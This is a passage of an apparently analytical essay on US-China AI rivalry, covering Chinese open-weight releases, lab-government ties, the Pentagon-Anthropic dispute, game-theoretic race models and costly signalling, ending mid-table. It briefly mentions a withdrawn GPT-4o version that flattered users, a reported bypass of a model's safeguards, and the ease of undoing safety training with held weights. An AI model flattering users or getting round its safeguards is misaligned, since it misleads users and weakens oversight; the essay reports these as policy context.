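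Chinese companies also differ in how openly they release their models. According to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, ByteDance publishes selected components while concentrating on its own apps. Baidu kept its models closed for years, then began releasing some openly. If Beijing were directing each release, the companies' choices should look more alike. The state could still be setting a general direction and leaving the details to the companies.

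Dean Ball attributed Chinese openness partly to a shortage of compute, but mostly to officials' failure to see the dangers. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues against assuming that the Communist Party is indifferent to AGI, because Chinese policy treats wide use and frontier research as reinforcing each other. Ball could still be right, since a government can want AGI badly and overlook its risks.

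Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offers the broader explanation that Beijing's priorities and limits on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than raw capability. According to American Affairs, an influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so the rewards go to whoever finds the best uses for it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how cheap open models help Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers, whose use of AI then produces real-world data. China would gain from this even if no American company downloaded a Chinese model.

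State spending fits this explanation fairly well. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* found that the government concentrated its support on chips and frameworks, the software engineers use to build models, and gave much less direct help to the models themselves. The committees' evidence of state funds and subsidised compute suggests that labs get some support, but a government can subsidise an industry without deciding what the industry gives away.

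These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| State strategy | Officials order or pay a reluctant lab to release its weights | Labs close their best models and keep their state support |
| Commercial need | Labs charge more or close models once they have enough customers | Labs keep giving away models they could sell at a profit |
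| Shortage of compute | Labs that obtain more chips stop releasing their best models | Labs stay just as open after the shortage ends |
| Official blindness to danger | Regulators ignore releases that greatly help hackers | Officials delay a release because of what attackers could do with it |
| Several races | State money goes mainly to factories, robots and wider use | State money shifts to a few labs training the largest models |

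Several of these explanations could be true at once. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) argues that openness has lasted because it serves several independent purposes. It predicts that Beijing will start restricting releases around late 2028, as the domestic industry consolidates, foreign users become locked in and models become interchangeable.

According to the House committees, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it imposed limits because officials feared cyberattacks, Ball's explanation would look weaker. If it waited until foreign companies depended on the models and then overruled labs that wanted to stay open, the committees' explanation would look much stronger. For now, the public evidence best supports a modest version of the committees' claim, that the state encourages and benefits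 from the practice, though labs also have their own reasons to follow it.

American officials can decide what to run on their own computers without settling this first. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". Cursor also had a commercial reason, since its new owner, SpaceX, makes competing models.

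The labs' motives matter more if the United States wants to negotiate. Beijing could agree to limit open release if it is state policy, but labs that release their weights to avoid losing customers would have a strong incentive to evade any agreement.

### How China reads American labs

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao studied the reaction in more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparable cases that the event did not affect. Xiao found that the release of AlphaGo led to a significant increase in Chinese military publications about AI.

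Xiao also found that the authors wrote about DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power, though DeepMind was a British lab whose main link to the United States was its owner, Google. The Hoover Institution similarly attributes the Chinese government's strong support for AI partly to fears of Western superiority after AlphaGo.

Xiao gives stronger evidence that AlphaGo alarmed Chinese military researchers than that they were wrong. Google could have put the same technology to military use. But the American government could not take Google's help for granted. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested.

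The connections have since become closer. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that America's adversaries may believe in nonexistent links between labs and the government, and cite Xiao's finding as an example. They also point to real links. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

By mid-2026 Chinese observers had more to cite. The Cairo Review reported that a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, had joined OpenAI's board, and that Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA. According to reports in June, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A reader in Beijing could conclude from these reports, without any bias, that Anthropic was helping the American state against China.

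Executives' speeches can add to the suspicion. Several leaders of American labs have compared the dangers of AI to those of nuclear weapons, usually to argue for better safeguards. An observer who already thinks the labs speak for the US government may take the comparison as a hint about American plans. Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison, though his company profits from selling chips as ordinary commercial goods.

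### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had already put the model into classified government systems. It said it would support lawful national-security work, but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these limits.

The Cairo Review describes this as a dispute about who sets the limits, since both sides wanted the military to use Claude. A military customer can argue that the law already determines what it may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations. A developer can reply that it knows its model's weaknesses best and should not have to abandon its values to win a contract.

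Anthropic describes itself as a willing partner of the government with two firm exceptions, while a critic would see a private business claiming authority that belongs to elected officials. Anthropic placed engineers at the NSA, so it is hard to argue that the company is generally unwilling to help its country. It could have had commercial reasons for its limits, such as keeping employees who dislike military work, but it also risked losing a very large customer.

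A commentator cited by Asia Times says that the Trump administration banned the federal government from using Claude, but that the military kept using it to choose bombing targets in Iran. If this is correct, the administration and the military were not acting together. The commentator treats the bombing as contrary to Anthropic's public position, but this use may not have crossed either of Anthropic's limits, because software that helps people choose targets is not necessarily a fully autonomous weapon.

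The June restrictions on Fable 5 led to a second dispute. Officials believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards, reportedly after an alert from Amazon's cloud business. Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review's account suggests that cloud companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision because nobody had settled who had the authority to make it.

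According to the same essay, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington would not let a company's values override national security, though the essay does not establish how widely they hold this view. Their conclusion is a reasonable judgement of what the American government wants, but as a judgement of Anthropic it would have been hard to disprove. If Anthropic had given way, it would have looked obedient, and when it resisted and suffered for it, analysts could still say that the state was in charge.

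### When can outsiders treat a lab and its state as one?

Observers in both countries tend to treat the other side's labs as arms of the state, as Jervis's work on perceived unity would predict. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, asserts that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries" between the state, the military and private companies. Some American analysts even consider Chinese labs effectively nationalised.

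The Chinese government has more ways to influence its labs, including security reviews, model registration, purchasing, access to compute and informal instructions from party officials. But The Cairo Review argues that it has reason to hold back, because the labs depend on skilled engineers, paying customers and the freedom to experiment. A lab that loses its best researchers after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state compute.

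The same essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, and contrasts them with Anthropic and OpenAI. The House committees evidently disagree about at least one lab, since their report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. McFaul and colleagues also found many private firms among the military's AI suppliers. Findings about one Chinese company may therefore not apply to another.

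Governments can reasonably treat a lab and its state as one when estimating what the state could get. If a Chinese lab builds a model that is very good at finding software flaws, an American official responsible for defending power stations should assume that the Chinese military can use it, because the Chinese government could demand access if the lab refused. The official would have much less reason to conclude that the military had ordered the model, or that the lab's next project would be a weapon. The distinction between a lab and its state would matter less in a war over Taiwan, since either government would probably take what it needed from its labs.

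Acting on the assumption can also help make it true. If Washington treats Chinese labs as part of the state, it has more reason to bring its own labs under closer control, which gives Beijing more reason to do the same. In June, an American executive order created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects this of them. President Trump has also shown interest in taking government stakes in leading labs.

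Disagreements between a lab and its government are the most useful evidence of how independent the lab is. When the two want the same thing, outsiders cannot tell whether the lab is obeying or agreeing. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed that the company would refuse some requests, and what the consequences of refusing might be. Chinese labs rarely argue with their government in public, which could mean they share its aims or are afraid to object.

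## Does better information about rivals make an AI race safer?

Better information about rivals can make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending on what labs learn. A lab that wrongly thinks a rival is about to overtake it may skip safety tests, and accurate information would prevent that mistake. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, quote Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But a lab that believed it was a year ahead may start skipping tests when it learns that its lead is two weeks.

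### A race between two teams

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Emery-Xu and colleagues later built a more general model that includes the original as a special case.

Two teams compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each team's capability is a random number from a range that both teams know, and each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution takes resources away from the race, so a team's performance is its capability minus its precaution. The team with the higher performance wins and deploys its technology. If the winner chose a precaution of 0.7, the technology has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms both teams equally.

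A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 minus the team's enmity, which measures how much the team minds losing. With an enmity of 0.8, a rival's safe win is worth 0.2.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.5, the follower has 1.3, and both know it. If the leader chose a precaution of 0.5, its performance would be 1.0, and the follower could win with a precaution just below 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if it let the leader win, so it would cut corners and overtake. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own precaution to 0.25. Its performance is then 1.25, and the follower would have to go below 0.05 to beat it. That is worth no more to the follower than losing, which gives it 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The general rule, up to a maximum of 1, is:

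leader's precaution = gap in capability / enmity = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

The chance of disaster is therefore 75%, although neither team has made a mistake. If the gap were 0.8 or more, the leader could take full precautions and still win.

Now suppose each team knows only its own capability. If every capability in the range is equally likely, a team's precaution equals its own capability divided by (1 + enmity). The same leader then chooses a precaution of 1.5 / 1.8 = 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 17%. A team this strong doesn't know how close the follower is, but it expects to face a weaker rival, so it can be careful.

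Secrecy increases the risk of disaster when the leader is weak and the follower is even weaker. If the leader has a capability of 0.9 and knows nothing about its rival, it chooses a precaution level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams knew that the follower's capability was only 0.1, the leader could take full precaution and eliminate the risk.

Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how common each kind of pair is. With an enmity of 0.8, the formulas give these average risks of disaster across all possible pairs:

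| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 1 | Capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 59% | 35% |

Disclosure reduces the risk slightly in the narrow range and increases it in the wide one. In the wide range, close pairs are much more common than weak ones, with a 19% chance that the two teams are within 0.2 of each other and a 1% chance that both are below 0.2. If enmity were 0.2 rather than 0.8, disclosure in the wide range would instead lower the average risk from 12% to 10%.

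Teams are safest when they don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would gain them anything. Real labs know a good deal about their own models, so this case is mostly useful as a benchmark.

### Adding luck

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, through a number they call decisiveness. If the two teams' performances are k₁ and k₂ and decisiveness is m, the first team's chance of winning is:

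P(first team wins) = e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. A team can therefore gain a lot by giving up a little safety in a decisive race, but very little when luck matters more.

This changes the effect of disclosure. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities from 0 to 1.44, knowing both teams' capabilities was safer than knowing only one's own when m was below about 6, and more dangerous when m was higher. At an m of 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, so openness can help even when luck doesn't dominate the outcome. When m falls and a lead becomes less decisive, teams that know they are level quickly become more careful, because they were cutting corners for a tiny lead that no longer guarantees victory. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from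 weak teams taking risks in case they are behind, and these teams are slower to change.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosure is most useful early in a technology's development, when nobody is sure which approach will work. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was greatly increasing its spending and keeping its results secret. The war would also explain the secrecy, so the example is consistent with their model but doesn't test it.

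By the same reasoning, hype is dangerous. If labs wrongly believe that a little more speed will decide the race, they will take the risks they would take if that were true, even when success depends largely on luck.

### Deploy or wait

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the decision to deploy a finished system. Two players are racing to build AGI, and the longer they wait to deploy, the more likely safety research is to make the system safe. The first to deploy gets the whole prize if the system is safe. If it isn't, both players suffer the same catastrophe.

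As an example with invented figures, suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a catastrophe would cost each player 500, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The two players can expect:

Leader: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30

Follower: −0.2 × 500 = −100

Deploying brings an expected loss, but a player that expects its rival to deploy anyway would rather lose 30 than 100. A worse catastrophe wouldn't change that choice. If it meant a loss of 1,000, the leader would expect −130 and the follower −200, so leading would still be better by 70. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

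All of this depends on the rival being able to deploy. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival was years away, the leader could choose between deploying now for −30 and deploying more safely later. With these figures, the leader could wait until the chance of safety passed 85%, when deployment becomes worthwhile. Tan therefore expects that confirming a rival is far behind would remove the pressure to deploy early. But confirming that a rival is close could set off a sprint, in which the player that is behind deploys an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan argues both points in prose rather than deriving them from the equations, which do not include uncertainty about the rival's progress.

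Information about a rival's safety work also matters in the model. Suppose the leader believes that its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe. Its expected loss from letting the rival go first is then 0.3 × 500 = 150 instead of 100, so it has more reason to deploy first. Tan calls this extra 50 the "saviour premium". If the rival is just as careful as the leader, evidence of that would remove the premium without revealing who is ahead. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear about DeepMind, though they worried more about the intentions of DeepMind's head than about its safety testing.

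### Why the models give different answers

In each model, the race becomes safer when rivals learn that the gap between them is wide and more dangerous when they learn that it is narrow. The overall results differ because the models rest on different assumptions about how often rivals are close and how much a small lead is worth. Tan assumes that the winner takes almost everything and that a rival will deploy if it can, so a close race is always dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck, which makes a close race less dangerous. Tan also cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from an accident exceeds the advantage of going first. Players in that model choose whether to race, whereas Tan's are already racing.

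A wide gap may not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap raises risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. The race in that model continues over time, so the result is not directly comparable with those for a single contest.

We can't tell from the race models whether the five to seven months between the best American and Chinese AI models is a wide gap or a narrow one. That depends partly on how long safety work takes. A leader that needs six weeks to test a model properly could do so and stay ahead, while one that needs a year could not. It also depends on whether being first by a few months would be decisive, and so far followers have repeatedly caught up with the leaders' earlier models.

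Correcting an error about a rival can reduce or increase the danger, depending on whether the rival was overestimated or underestimated. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 0.8 believe the gap between them is 0.2 when it is really 0.6. The leader will choose a precaution of 0.25, although the real gap would allow 0.75, so correcting the error would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 25%. If they believe the gap is 0.6 when it is really 0.2, correcting them would raise the leader's chance of causing a disaster from 25% to 75%. Underestimating a rival leaves a government badly prepared for the rival's model, but it may also let the leading lab work more carefully.

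### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

These models cover accidents, but governments also worry that an AI race could lead to war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays by contributors who disagree about what would make war more likely. The collection is from the research organisation RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

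The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when rivals will know that something powerful is coming but not who is close to it or what they plan to do. Judging this is harder than it was with nuclear weapons, because progress in AI is hidden in code, data and private computer clusters. She points to the repeated crises of 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals could follow it through published evaluations, computing use and disclosures about models. AGI might then help governments predict how others would react in a crisis.

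Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger. His essay does not answer Kreps directly, but the editors contrast the two. Brundage argues that competition is already making companies cut corners. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, while outside testers now often get days or weeks. Better testing methods could explain some of this, but he thinks that if they did, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. He cites OpenAI's withdrawal of a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Fast progress also leaves governments less time to understand a crisis, and automated military systems could escalate one before anyone intervened.

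The nuclear example gives Kreps less support than she suggests. Most of the crises she mentions came after both countries had the bomb, so the ambiguity did not end when the weapons arrived. Brundage points out that the Cold War became more stable only after a long period in which governments developed ideas about deterrence, opened channels for talks and agreed on ways to build confidence. A faster race would leave less time for this.

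Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timetables. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up development could remove many years of ambiguity. Brundage expects AI that can do almost all valuable computer work by the end of 2027, which would leave little ambiguity to remove. Both want rivals to be able to observe more. The benefits Kreps describes come mostly from that openness, and she gives little reason to think openness requires faster development. She admits that a country that opens up alone could put itself at a disadvantage, and a faster race would probably make countries more reluctant to take that risk.

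### Would a state attack to stop a rival?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists possible targets, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models and the people who build them. An attacker could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination.

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what AI can do. A state might attack because it thinks a rival is about to gain an unbeatable advantage, even if no such advantage exists. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. This will be difficult for the United States, because its companies have strong reasons to exaggerate when seeking investment.

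The most alarming belief would be that AI could make a country's nuclear weapons useless. James Fearon, who developed the theory that private information can cause war, thinks this is very unlikely. Even with a much better AI system, an attacker would need either a first strike that destroyed every weapon or an almost perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its small nuclear arsenal.

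In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, are less confident. In their thought experiment, AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 there would have been a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. Fearon would answer that a country can protect its weapons in other ways, but new submarines and launchers take years to build, and a country could feel exposed in the meantime. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

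The weaker side's incentive to attack depends on how it expects AI to develop. Pruet and colleagues reason that if the benefits arrive gradually, it has little motive to attack, because it would lose more in a war than by staying behind. Attacking looks better if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model of nuclear programmes by Bas and Coe, in which a strong state's estimate of when a rival will finish its weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does.

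Better information can therefore prevent an attack or cause one here too. In an invented example, a successful attack would do the attacking government 40 units of harm, and a rival's decisive advantage would do it 100. Attacking makes sense if the government thinks the chance of that advantage is above 40%. A government that puts the chance at 30% will hold back, but proof that the rival is about to succeed would make it attack. A government that starts at 50% would attack unless it learned that the danger wasn't real. Ambiguity can cause a war, as Kreps says, but it can also prevent one. Better knowledge of a rival can also encourage an attack by making a government more confident of winning or by revealing a gap in the rival's defences.

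Mueller doubts that major war is likely, because leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks, wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years, and a war between great powers would obviously be very costly. He sees no clear reason why deterrence would work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous. China may also prefer to let American labs go first, then steal or copy what they learn and put it to use faster. Burdette, Mueller and two RAND colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

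Mueller is more concerned about small attacks, such as sabotage or hacking, which a state might hope to keep secret. An attacker who doesn't expect to be identified is hard to deter. Such attacks would probably do less damage, but they could escalate if the victim discovered who was responsible. Information that helps trace attacks seems to make everyone safer, because it discourages attackers without revealing how close any lab is to the frontier.

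### What evidence is there?

The race models show what follows from their assumptions. Their authors chose the values for enmity and decisiveness, and nobody can read these off a real AI lab. To connect their results to history, Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one example for each combination of secrecy and distance:

| | Rivals close | Rivals far apart |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles in the 1950s: high risk |
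| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: high risk | Countries that accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The space race fits best. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme little priority, but he sped it up after the public launch of Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa is a weaker example, because it had no close rival racing to build the same weapon. Countries also had many reasons to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including access to civilian nuclear technology.

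The missile race is partly evidence against the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. But the United States kept building missiles after its officials learned in 1961 that they were ahead. In the model, a leader who learned this would have slowed down.

Statistical research on arms races and war has produced mixed results, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Early studies found that wars were more common after rapid arms build-ups, but later work found no added risk from short build-ups. Sample (1997) found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that nuclear build-ups and races between bitter rivals were not. These studies count weapons and wars, so they provide little evidence about whether governments would have behaved differently if they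 had known more about each other.

Parts of the argument have more direct evidence. The shorter testing periods that Brundage describes are consistent with the claim that competition makes labs less cautious, though they don't show how much the labs knew about one another. The long record of successful deterrence supports Mueller's doubts about a major war, but it comes from a world without AGI. The invasion of Iraq shows that a government may go to war over weapons that do not exist, and that accurate reports from inspectors may not stop it.

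## Can a developer or its government make good intentions believable?

A lab that means no harm would like its rivals to know this, but a lab that does mean harm can publish the same reassurance. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk" because anyone can make them without giving anything up. An honest lab therefore needs a costly signal, one that a dishonest lab would not find worth copying.

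### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 Fearon described two ways for a state to make a signal costly. It can spend something it will never get back, or it can arrange to suffer later if it breaks its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that these differ in when the state bears the loss and whether the loss depends on what it does next. Those two differences allow four combinations, so Quek added the two Fearon had not described. CSET then applied all four to AI.

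| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays nothing | Publicly promising to test every model before release |
| Sunk cost | Now | None | Building an expensive testing centre |
| Instalment cost | Later | None | Agreeing to years of outside checks on how it uses its chips |
| Reducible cost | Now | It recovers some of the cost | Making its models easier to inspect, then selling them to cautious customers |

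Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an ally's country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. An actor may stop paying instalments, so a developer that agrees to years of outside checks may also need to sign a contract with penalties for ending them early.

Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantánamo. This did little to help the United States win a war, but it would have reduced American losses in one, so the threat to fight became more believable. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Khrushchev received that report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

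Kennedy wanted to show that he was willing to fight, but a developer that wants to reassure its rivals needs the opposite arrangement, in which it recovers its costs by behaving peacefully.

### When does a cost separate honest actors from dishonest ones?

A signal separates a restrained actor from an aggressive one when two conditions hold:

cost to the restrained actor < what the restrained actor gains from being trusted

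cost to the aggressive actor > what the aggressive actor gains from being trusted

Suppose, for example, that trust is worth 20 to a lab that wants a long partnership, but only 8 to a lab that plans to cheat and expects its partners to find out within a year. Only the first lab would gain by sending a signal that costs 10, so partners can use the signal to tell the two apart.

Powerful AI can reverse these values. Suppose that being trusted is worth 5 to any developer, because it brings customers and keeps regulators away. An aggressive developer also expects that, if others leave it alone, it will have a 10% chance of seizing a gain of 1,000 later. Trust is then worth:

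Restrained developer: 5

Aggressive developer: 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 105

The aggressive developer will pay a sunk cost of up to 105 to show goodwill, but the restrained one will pay no more than 5. If the cost is 4, both will pay it and rivals will learn nothing. If it is 50, only the aggressive developer will pay, so an expensive display of goodwill would be a reason for suspicion.

There are two ways to solve this problem. One is to find an act that would harm an aggressive developer more than a restrained one. By opening its computers to inspectors, a restrained developer might lose 3 in time, while an aggressive one might lose 200 because the inspectors would discover its plans. The other is to make the loss depend on later behaviour. Suppose each developer gives a neutral party a deposit of 1,100, which it will lose if it abuses its position. The restrained developer expects to get its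 money back. The aggressive one would lose 1,100 to gain 1,000, so it won't abuse its position either. Rivals still can't tell the two apart, but they have less need to because the deposit deters abuse.

### Why promises weaken as power grows

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, a strategy they call "restraint". Rivals fear that AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that ability indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is technically possible, but a government that believed it was might attack first.

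Patell and Guest argue that restraint would serve American interests, since a war with a comparable power would severely harm even the winner. They are answering the objection that restraint would be a concession to America's adversaries. They add that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

Their mathematical model has two states. The first is either restrained or aggressive, and it chooses a signal. The second sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it doesn't attack, the first state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

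Patell and Guest prove that sunk and instalment costs cannot separate the two types in this game. An aggressive state gains more from avoiding war than a restrained one, because it expects to dominate its rival afterwards. Any signal so burdensome that the aggressive state would rather fight than send it would therefore make the restrained state prefer war too. Tying hands can work if the penalty for abuse is at least as large as the gain from it, but then both types make the promise and keep it, as with the deposit. The promise reveals a state's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive state so fears losing its lead that it would rather fight immediately than leave its advantage unused.

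The proof about sunk costs assumes that a signal is equally burdensome whether the sender's intentions are good or bad. It therefore does not rule out measures such as inspections, which are much more burdensome for a state with something to hide.

Patell and Guest identify two problems that powerful AI makes worse. One is the "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today becomes small once a state is much stronger. If the later gain in the example rose from 1,000 to 10,000, a deposit of 1,100 would no longer deter anyone. Damage to a state's reputation would also matter less. Other countries normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary either, especially if the country seemed to benefit.

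The "type shift" problem is that a state's intentions can change after it sends the signal. A new leader may be more aggressive, or the same leader may become more aggressive once domination looks achievable. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a government would attack if it put the danger above 40%. It would therefore attack if it saw a 50% chance of its rival turning aggressive later, even if it were certain that the rival's present leaders were sincere. Companies have the same problem, and their aims can change even faster.

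### Making abuse impossible

Patell and Guest's alternative is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that removes the option of abuse. The United States could build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. It could also build AI that has these abilities but refuses to use them against other countries, even when its operator asks.

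A complete guarantee would remove the need to judge intentions, but Patell and Guest acknowledge several obstacles. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds its weights can cheaply undo its safety training. Rivals would have to confirm both that the models they knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Even a harmless model might help scientists invent something with military uses. It might also help build a successor without the same limits, and locking those limits into every later model could also lock in mistakes.

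For the near future, they suggest combining weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand more control over first strikes and covert operations. Each measure would make abuse slightly harder or more embarrassing. Some could backfire. For example, a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

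Patell and Guest also describe more speculative mechanisms. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost that need never expire, which avoids the problem of a state waiting to get its deposit back before attacking. But a powerful enough United States might seize the chips by force, so the host would have to act first.

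Another idea is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. Its owner would have a reason to trick it into detecting a false attack, and an enemy would have a reason to hide a real one. A simpler limit, such as a missile that disables itself over a particular country, would be harder to fool. A third mechanism would automatically shut down important American assets after a first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

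They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept these mechanisms today. A developer could help with some of them, for example by writing the model specification, but it could not offer the guarantee alone. Its government might demand the model and remove the limits, so a developer's promise can't reassure a foreign government that mainly fears the developer's government.

### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

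These obstacles are greatest when a rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states.

Suppose the rival will attack if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 40%. If it is certain that the United States will gain the advantage and thinks there is an 80% chance of abuse, American signals have to halve that figure. Now suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the advantage is possible, and an 80% chance that the United States will get it if so. The chance of being dominated is then:

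0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

American signals now need to lower the estimated chance of abuse only from 80% to about 60%, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 38%. They could therefore prevent a war even if they are too weak to prove good intentions.

The promise may only have to last until the rival expects to catch up. If it expects to do so within five years, it needs to believe in American restraint only for those five years.

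This is the most persuasive part of the paper, because ordinary diplomacy might achieve the step it proposes. It also suggests that reassurance will become harder with time. If AI progress convinces rivals that a decisive advantage is real and that the United States is about to get it, they will need much stronger evidence about American intentions.

### How people respond to costly signals

The theory assumes that people who receive a signal understand what the sender gave up or risked to send it, and draw the right conclusion. Researchers have tested this assumption mostly with threats.

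Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had participants play a bargaining game for real incentives, some online and others in a laboratory at MIT. Quek randomly gave some senders more reason to stand firm, and these senders were more likely to pay for a costly signal, as the theory predicts. But the receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Even a free threat deterred 51% of the receivers online and 56% of those in the laboratory. An AI developer could make the same mistake as these senders if it sent a sincere, costly signal and assumed that its rivals had understood it.

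Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each participant read about Country X, which threatened to go to war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. The threat cost X nothing, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry it out, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The average ratings were:

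| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
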